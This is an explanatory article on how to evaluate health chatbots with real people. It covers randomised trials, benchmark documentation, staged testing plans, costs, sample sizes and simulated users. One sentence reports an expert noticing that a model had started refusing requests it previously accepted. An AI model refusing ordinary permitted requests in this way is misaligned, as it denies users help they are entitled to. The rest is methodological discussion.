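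*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 adult users of Google's health app to an ordinary chatbot or one of two structured versions, to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Only 1,656 people started, and the analysis covers 802. After removing empty, off-topic and ineligible conversations, the researchers kept 46% of those with the structured versions but 37% of those with the ordinary one. The remaining groups were not quite alike. For example, 35% of the conversations with the structured versions were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23% of those with the ordinary chatbot. Most of the results held after adjusting for such differences, but the comparison is still weaker than one between intact randomised groups.

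### Choices that matter more than realism

A study of any of these kinds can still fail to measure help, and one common reason is that its mix of cases differs from the real one. Suppose a chatbot improves decisions by 8 points for minor complaints and 6 points for emergencies, but makes them 5 points worse for problems that need an ordinary appointment. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 3 points. If the real mix is 30% minor complaints, 5% emergencies and 65% ordinary appointments, decisions get worse by about half a point on average. *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* notes that cases written by experts lack the population weights needed for this calculation.

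The control group should have its usual tools. Tan and colleagues compared chatbots only with each other, so their study can't show whether either kind prepares patients better than a web search or a list on paper. Usual tools now often include AI, so researchers have to decide whether to let the control group use it. If they exclude it, the study measures what AI adds. To measure what the product being tested adds, they need to let the control group use any tool. A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs this second comparison, and should record which tools the control group used.

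An evaluation should measure something the user decides or does. In Tan's study, 74% of people with a structured version of the chatbot felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57% with the ordinary version. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported seeing a clinician. Among them, 72% of the structured group and 69% of the ordinary group had raised the topics they had prepared. That is too few people to show whether feeling prepared changed what they did. The patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, although the test looked for correlations above 0.30 and could have missed weaker ones.

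Evaluators should also test the product people will use. Tan's chatbots all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions, so a benchmark of the underlying model would have given them all the same score. The structured versions asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, and built a list of questions for the clinician. Clinicians judged 67% of the completed conversations with these versions comprehensive, compared with 51% for the ordinary chatbot.

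Products can also change during a study. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept. The Boston researchers themselves switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 chats. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a fixed version, or at least make it visible by recording every change.

Finally, the participants should include people who find chatbots or medical language difficult. The Boston study required patients to use a computer instead of a phone, have an account on the clinic's website, and speak English as their main language. Its patients were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. However, 38% of participants used chatbots less than once a month or never, so the study did include people with little experience of AI. Paskov's experts suggest measuring this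 experience in advance and balancing the groups on it. They also suggest training participants, but the results then apply to trained users, and most of the public will have had no training.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues want designers of medical benchmarks to state their test's assumptions on a form called the BenchmarkCard. The designers record what the benchmark is for, who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the necessary information, whether the exchange has several turns, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital then marks which of these assumptions hold for its own patients. If doctors wrote the examples but patients will write the messages, the hospital knows to check that difference.

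*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier form with the same name as Raman and colleagues' form. It covers the aims, methods, data and limitations of benchmarks in general. Its designers tested it with people who build and use benchmarks, but Raman and colleagues have not yet tested theirs.

A card can list four mismatches without showing whether they cost 2 points of accuracy or 60. Raman and colleagues therefore combine it with staged evaluation, which has five steps:

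1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect real messages and conversations.
3. Measure how much accuracy the model loses on them, and improve it until the loss is acceptably small.
4. Rank the assumptions that conversations can't test, such as whether users follow the advice, by how much they matter and how little is known about them.
5. Run experiments with people on the most important ones.

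They also propose a public database of trials, so that one hospital could rely on another's results instead of repeating the work.

Raman and colleagues respond to concerns about the expense of these evaluations by saying that the early steps need only a few samples, but a few samples can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose a model is right on 95% of doctors' descriptions and 83% of patients' own messages, as in their analysis of the Oxford data. A standard test on 30 patient messages would miss the drop about 40% of the time, and the hospital might conclude that the wording didn't matter. It is safer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and continue only when the data rule out anything larger.

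### Interactive and centaur evaluations

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses harms that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence or relying on a chatbot instead of seeking professional help. The paper defines an evaluation as interactive if it follows a conversation over several turns or measures the conversation's effect on the user. Its method is to choose a realistic situation, write down how a model's behaviour might affect a person, and then decide how much human participation the test needs. For example, a chatbot's warmth might increase a user's trust, which might lead them to put off seeing a doctor. The researcher would vary the warmth and measure both the trust and the delay.

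Once experiments have established such a link, developers could test for the behaviour alone, without recruiting participants. This is probably the proposal's most useful idea for measuring help as well as harm. If experiments showed that patients make better decisions when a model asks questions in a certain way, an inexpensive automatic test could check whether new models ask questions that way. Developers would still have to repeat the experiment occasionally, because the link may weaken as models and users change.

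Ethics is the main obstacle, because researchers can't knowingly expose vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users for such cases. As they acknowledge, simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups, so the method is less reliable for some of the people who most need protection.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and a model solve a task together and receive a joint score. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the idea as a formula:

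Y = f(K, L)

The quality of the result is Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the minutes of human time. Unassisted performance is then f(0, L), model-alone performance is f(K, 0), and assisted performance is f(K, L). Besides the gain from assistance, f(K, L) − f(0, L), the evaluator can calculate what the person adds to the model, f(K, L) − f(K, 0), and how much another minute of the person's time improves the result.

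Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope that joint scores for people and AI will encourage developers to build AI that supports people instead of replacing them. But when a model is much more accurate than its users, a person and model together will often score highest if the person copies the model's answer. A joint score could then favor AI that replaces people, which its supporters want to avoid. This matters less for a health chatbot, since a patient who follows good advice still benefits.

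Joint scores also depend on who the person is. The lab suggests running these evaluations with online workers, within real products, or as competitions. If teams bring their own people to a competition, a weaker model could win because the people working with it were more capable. Randomly assigning people to models would solve this. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, so no results yet show how well they work.

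### A plan for testing a health chatbot

Suppose a regional health service wants to put a chatbot on its website to help adults decide where to seek care. It first writes down the hypothesis that people with the chatbot will choose the right care more often than people with their usual sources, without under-reacting to emergencies more often. It also commits to testing a single version of the chatbot. The thresholds in this plan are invented, and a real service would have to justify its own.

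1. The team asks recent callers to describe in their own words why they called, and adds a large separate set of emergencies. It enters these messages on the finished website and answers the chatbot's questions from a script. Clinicians judge what a patient who followed the whole reply would do. The team stops if the advice is no more accurate than the choices people already make, because even users who followed it perfectly would gain nothing. It also stops if the chatbot repeatedly tells people with any one kind of emergency to stay at home.

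2. Thirty volunteers, half of whom rarely use chatbots, work through written cases while a researcher watches. Simulated users look for further faults. This stage can't measure a gain, but it can show that people overlook the chatbot's questions or misread its advice. The team doesn't continue until two rounds in a row have revealed no new fault that could delay urgent care.

3. The team randomly assigns a larger sample of adults to three groups, balanced by health literacy and experience with AI. The first group uses its usual sources and the second uses the chatbot. The third reads the advice that the chatbot gives when it has the full case. Everyone chooses a level of care before and after. The team stops unless the plausible range for the chatbot group's gain lies entirely above zero and rules out a rise of more than 3 points in under-triaged emergencies. If only the third group does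 well, the chatbot needs to get better at finding out the facts. If the third group does badly too, the advice itself or its presentation has to change.

4. Patients who have already booked an appointment, and whom staff have judged not to need emergency care, look into their own symptoms. Half use the chatbot while a clinician watches, and half use their usual sources. All of them write down what they would do before the clinician says anything, so the clinician's corrections can't affect the result. The team pauses after ten patients to read the transcripts. It pauses again the first time the chatbot misses an emergency, and ends the study if this happens a second time.

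5. The website offers the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the visitors who agree to let the team see their health records. Reviewers who don't know who had access look for hospital admissions that earlier care would probably have prevented. The team also counts unnecessary emergency visits. An independent committee examines the results at five fixed times and stops the release if preventable admissions are clearly higher in the group with access. Everyone gets the chatbot only if, at the planned end, people with access have used care more appropriately and the data rule out the rise in preventable admissions that the service had defined as unacceptable.

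The committee needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5% because it checks the results more than once. If the chatbot made no difference and the committee used 5% at each of five checks, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once.

If the supplier later changes the model or its instructions, the service repeats the first two stages. It also repeats the third if the new version asks different questions or gives noticeably different advice.

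### What developers and regulators do now

Developers already run some studies with users. Google ran the Boston and appointment-preparation studies, and OpenAI took part in the first study of AI Consult in Nairobi. All three are useful, but none compared members of the public who used a chatbot with those who used their usual sources.

Developers also run experiments on whether a model could help people do something dangerous, and sometimes report them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts concerned misuse. One expert complained that system cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of one that leaves out details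 for safety reasons. Those reasons would hardly apply to a study of how people choose between a GP and an ambulance. Only one of the experts worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss much of what companies do internally.

The legal duties that Paskov and colleagues describe also concern safety. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. A company could presumably meet these requirements without finding out whether its users make better decisions.

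The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments on how to assess risk, what to evaluate before devices go on sale, and how to monitor them afterwards. As a consultation, the paper doesn't oblige anyone to run a user study. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

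According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's framework rates a device by how independently it operates and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. A general chatbot might then go unregulated even if people use it for the same decisions as a regulated product.

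Rating devices by how independently they act could also make a health chatbot look safer than it is, because the user makes the final decision. This protects users only if they reliably catch the chatbot's mistakes, and the Oxford participants were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

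## What evaluation with people costs

Participants' pay is often one of the smaller costs of an evaluation with people. In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. For ChatBench, Chang and colleagues paid $5 for about 25 minutes' work, plus 10 cents for each right answer, up to $1.30. Pay for the 650 people in the main study therefore came to at most about $4,100.

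These sums leave out the recruitment website's fee and nearly all the skilled work. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors, with an average of 24 years in practice, to write and check the cases, and they ran three pilots to improve the instructions. One researcher's annual salary would be more than ten times the participants' total pay.

### Automated benchmarks and clinical trials

Automated benchmarks are not always cheaper than evaluation with people. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, gives upper estimates of $940 to test Llama 3.3 and $1,571 to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models can cost much more to test because they write at length before they answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 on a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder reports that running the company's full index of ten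 benchmarks on the same model cost $9,940. That is more than twice the total paid to the Oxford participants.

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, vary even more in price. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection from a well-known leaderboard at about $800, but a single benchmark could cost up to $2,829. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro 141 times on *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on a patient's behalf, cost only about $202. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking is rising even though the price of running a model of a given ability is falling.

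An evaluator can rerun an automated benchmark on every new version of a model without recruiting anyone. The Oxford design requires another 600 responses for each new model. At the same rate of pay, these would cost only about £730, but someone has to recruit the participants, deal with technical faults and analyse the answers.

Trials with patients cost much more. *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022) cites a median of £1.43 million for trials in a large British public programme between 2011 and 2016, or about £3,000 per participant. For the trials that support new drugs in the United States, the median was $41,413 per participant. These trials mostly tested treatments, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of testing a chatbot. At £3,000 per participant, the later Nairobi trial of AI Consult, which had 9,691 patients, would have cost about £29 million.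 It almost certainly cost far less. The researchers followed patients by phone, which is much cheaper than examining them repeatedly.

### How many people a study needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a gain the study has to detect. The formula used earlier for the Nairobi trial also applies here. It is n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)², where p is the share of people who choose correctly without the chatbot and q is the share who choose correctly with it. About 43% of the Oxford participants chose the right level of care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53%, a study needs 7.84 × (0.245 + 0.249) / 0.01, or about 390 people per group. The table gives the numbers for other gains, assuming each person gives one answer and is paid at Oxford's rate.

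| Gain to detect | People per group | Pay for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 | £430 |
| 10 points | 390 | £1,760 |
| 5 points | 1,550 | £7,000 |
| 2 points | 9,650 | £43,400 |

Halving the gain a study must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. Paying participants is still cheap for a study that can detect a 5-point gain, and a gain of that size would matter a great deal to a service with millions of users.

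Checking that a chatbot is safe in emergencies takes more people than detecting a moderate gain. Suppose 20% of people under-react to emergencies whether or not they use the chatbot, and a health service wants to rule out the chatbot raising that share by more than 3 percentage points. The study would need about 2,800 people per group (7.84 × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.03²), all reading about an emergency. A study with a realistic mix of cases would need many times more, because most people would read about something minor.

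### Why more people can't replace more cases

These calculations treat the written cases as fixed. But a health service wants to know how people will do with their real problems, so the cases are a sample too, and a small sample of cases gives an uncertain answer however many people take part. Lee Cronbach, whose work on construct validity is discussed above, later developed generalisability theory with colleagues to deal with this kind of problem. The theory divides the error in a score among its sources, such as which people took part and which questions they got.

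For the gain from a chatbot, a simple version is

error variance = C/k + P/n

where k is the number of cases, n is the number of people in each group, C measures how much the true gain differs from case to case, and P measures how much individual answers vary. Increasing n reduces only the second term.

Suppose the gain averages zero but typically differs by 15 points between cases, because the chatbot is good at explaining hay fever and bad at recognising gallstones. Then C is 0.15², or 0.0225. With 43% of people right in each group, P is 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.49. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the error variance.

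| Cases | People per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | ±10.9 points |
| 10 | 6,000 | ±9.5 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | ±9.3 points |
| 50 | 600 | ±7.0 points |
| 50 | 6,000 | ±4.5 points |

When a study uses only ten cases, recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate. The Oxford experiment's margin of error of about 6 points applies only to the ten cases it used. If gains vary between cases as much as in this example, the margin for everyday illnesses in general would be almost twice as wide.

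Adding cases can also be better value than adding participants. If each case takes £500 of doctors' time, going from 10 to 50 cases costs £20,000 and cuts the margin from 10.9 points to 7. Spending the same money on participants' pay would add about 4,400 people to each group but cut the margin only to 9.5 points.

The formula assumes that researchers drew the cases at random from the problems people have. If doctors chose only textbook examples, adding more of them would make the estimate more precise without making the sample more representative.

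Some studies cover many tasks with few people on each. In the customer-service study that compared simulated users with people, Zhou and colleagues covered 165 tasks with only three people per task, accepting that they would learn little about any single task. A developer who wants to know which illnesses the chatbot handles badly needs more people per case. Even Oxford's 60 responses per case in each group give the accuracy on one case only to within about 13 percentage points either way.

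### Results that arrive late

Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than eight weeks, between 21 August and 14 October 2024. The journal article appeared almost sixteen months later, on 9 February 2026. By then, newer models had superseded all three models in the study. Developers now release models in quick succession. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines released models within four days of each other in November 2026.

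Recruiting people caused little of this delay. Researchers who register their analysis in advance can write the code while they wait for data, and they can post the results before peer review. A developer that ran the same experiment before a release could have the main result in two or three months.

Findings about people also stay useful for longer than findings about a model. Many users leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, and a new model will have the same users. The Oxford results are therefore still a good guide to what an evaluator should look for, but they don't reliably show how much today's chatbots help, because a newer model may ask about the missing symptoms.

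### Risk, consent and privacy

Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants, who would not be harmed if a chatbot told them to ignore an invented headache. People who ask about their own symptoms may put off care they need if the chatbot gives them bad advice. Researchers should tell them before they agree to take part that the chatbot may be wrong, who will read their conversation, and how quickly anyone would notice an emergency, especially if nobody will read the conversation until the next day.

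Medical researchers usually justify assigning patients at random on the grounds that nobody yet knows which group will do better. A chatbot trial can meet this standard, since the evidence doesn't show whether current chatbots improve people's decisions. People in the control group keep their usual sources, so they lose little. For people who already ask chatbots about their health, a supervised study may be safer than what they do now. But researchers who invite people who would otherwise have phoned a nurse are exposing them to a new risk. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests only after a chatbot has succeeded with written cases.

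Privacy also becomes harder to protect. Before releasing ChatBench, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the conversations of 823 participants for personal data. It flagged three people, and the researchers checked by hand and removed one person's conversations. The participants in ChatBench were answering exam questions, but in a study of real illnesses almost every conversation would contain private medical details, so researchers could share far fewer of them.

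A badly designed study also wrongs its participants, who take a risk without helping anyone learn much. Pirosca and colleagues examined 1,640 medical trials and found that 62% had a high risk of bias, so readers can have little confidence in their results. They want ethics committees to refuse any trial that has no statistician or expert in research methods. They also cite earlier work in which common faults included leaving patients out of the analysis and handling missing data poorly, both of which researchers can fix at the design stage for very little money. Chatbot studies are prone to the same faults, because many people given access never use the chatbot and many others don't answer the follow-up.

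### Control groups that use AI anyway

People in the control group may refuse to give up AI, as some of METR's programmers did, or agree and then use it anyway. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of right choices from 43% to 53%, but 40% of the control group use a similar one. The control group's accuracy rises to 47%, and the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 6. The study then needs about 1,090 people in each group instead of 390.

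Short tasks reduce this problem, since most people can do without AI for twenty minutes. Researchers can also check for cheating. Chang and colleagues worried that a bonus for right answers would tempt people to look them up, so they ran pilots with and without it. Accuracy was only 3 points higher with the bonus, which suggests that few people cheated.

When people bring their own problems over several weeks, banning tools is unrealistic. If both groups can use whatever tools they like, the gain will probably be smaller, so the study has to be larger to detect it.

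### Sharing cases, controls and conversations

Much of the cost of an experiment comes from preparing it, and evaluators can share that work. With a common bank of cases, questions and scoring rules, each team wouldn't have to hire its own doctors, and the results would be comparable. The main danger is that published cases end up in models' training data. Bean and colleagues wrote new cases partly to avoid this. A shared bank would need to keep some cases private and replace the published ones regularly.

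Evaluators can also use one control group for several chatbots. Four separate studies that each compare one chatbot with people's usual sources need eight groups, or 3,120 people at 390 per group. One study of all four chatbots needs five groups, or 1,950 people. The Oxford experiment used one control group for three models, which reduced the number of responses from 3,600 to 2,400.

Medical researchers run platform trials, which stay open for years while treatments join and leave. A platform for chatbots could add each new model as it came out, with the ethics approval, software and recruitment already in place. It would have to keep recruiting a control group of people who use their usual sources, because those sources change too, as search engines did when they added AI-written answers. If the organisers compared a new model with the old control group, they would mix up the effect of the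 model with the effect of better search results.

Reusing old conversations saves the most money but tests less. An evaluator can give a new model the opening messages that real people wrote and check whether it asks about what they left out. The rest of each conversation is unusable once the new model replies, because the person's next message responded to a different chatbot. The evaluator also can't learn what the person would have decided after using the new model. Old messages are therefore useful for quickly testing each new version, but they are a poor way to estimate how much the model helps people.

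Dropping uninformative questions could also save money. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The same method might help a hospital choose between two chatbots with fewer cases, but it would be unsuitable for estimating how much either one helps, because the remaining cases would no longer match the mix that patients bring.

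### Combining simulated and real answers

Simulated users are cheap but tend to do better than real people. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a large number of simulated answers and corrects them with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of the many simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) wherever both exist

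Suppose simulated users choose the right care in 60% of 10,000 runs. For each of another 400 runs, on cases drawn from the same source, the researchers also have a real person's answer. In those 400, the simulated users are right 61% of the time and the people 44%, which is 17 points lower. Subtracting 17 points from the 60% gives an estimate of 43% for people. This is slightly below the observed 44% because the 400 cases were probably a little easier than average, as the simulated users did one point better on them.

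The simulator can be badly wrong on average without biasing the estimate, since the correction removes the error. The saving depends only on how well its answers track people's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with a very large number of simulated answers,

people needed = people needed without the simulator × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between simulated and human answers. An improved version of the method gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly, and none when r is zero.

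| Correlation | Saving | Instead of 390 people | Instead of 1,550 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 390 | 1,550 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 310 | 1,240 |
| 0.65 | 42% | 225 | 895 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 140 | 560 |

In ChatBench, the model's own accuracy correlated at 0.45 with its users' accuracy, and the simulator trained on real conversations reached about 0.65 for one of the two models. These correlations use averages over several people per question, and a single person's answer is harder to predict. If the correlation with single answers were 0.3, the saving would be only 9%.

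The table also assumes equally good predictions for both groups, but a simulated chatbot user does not predict how people do with a search engine. With a correlation of 0.8 in the chatbot group and no predictions for the control group, the number of participants needed falls from 390 to about 260 per group, a reduction of a third instead of 64%.

Adding simulated responses to human data has so far improved precision only modestly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. In another application, to two social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. Simulated responses may not yet improve precision at all in studies of medical advice, because simulated patients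 in the Oxford study hardly predicted which cases real people would get right.

Replacing people with simulated users altogether is riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also report that when researchers repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants, the simulations produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. An evaluator who relied on such participants could easily find a benefit from a chatbot that does nothing for real users. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) shows that the more a model's answers differ from people's, the fewer people a simulated sample can stand in for, so running more simulations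 doesn't solve the problem.

Hullman and colleagues think simulation is better suited to planning. Researchers can try many designs on simulated users, find confusing instructions, and then pay people to test only the most promising design.

### Weighing the test against an untested release

Whether a study is worth its price depends on how many people will use the chatbot and how sure its owner already is that it helps. Suppose a health service expects its chatbot to influence a million decisions a year for three years. The chatbot will either raise or lower the share of right decisions by 5 percentage points, or 50,000 decisions a year. A study would take six months, and for simplicity we can assume its result is always correct.

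If both outcomes are equally likely, releasing the chatbot untested gains nothing on average. Testing first gives a 50% chance of two and a half years of benefit, or 62,500 extra right decisions on average. Even if the whole study cost £500,000, each extra right decision would cost £8.

Users also miss out on a helpful chatbot while the study runs. If the service were 95% sure that the chatbot helps, releasing it immediately would gain 135,000 right decisions on average, compared with about 119,000 if it tested first. The two choices have equal average gains when the service is about 86% sure. Given the Oxford results, a high benchmark score is not enough to justify that much confidence.

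The example treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. One missed heart attack is worse than many unnecessary appointments, so a service worried about such errors should require more confidence in the chatbot before skipping the test. The example also assumes that nobody would discover the harm if the chatbot were released untested. That is often realistic, since a service with no comparison group can't tell whether its users would have done better without the chatbot. Offering the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of users avoids part of the dilemma, because some people benefit while the service measures the effect.

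Developers usually pay for tests, but users suffer most of the harm from bad advice, so developers have less reason to test than the public has to want testing. Outside funding can help. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) announced a $60 million fund, shared with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. At the median cost of the British trials, that would pay for about thirty studies.
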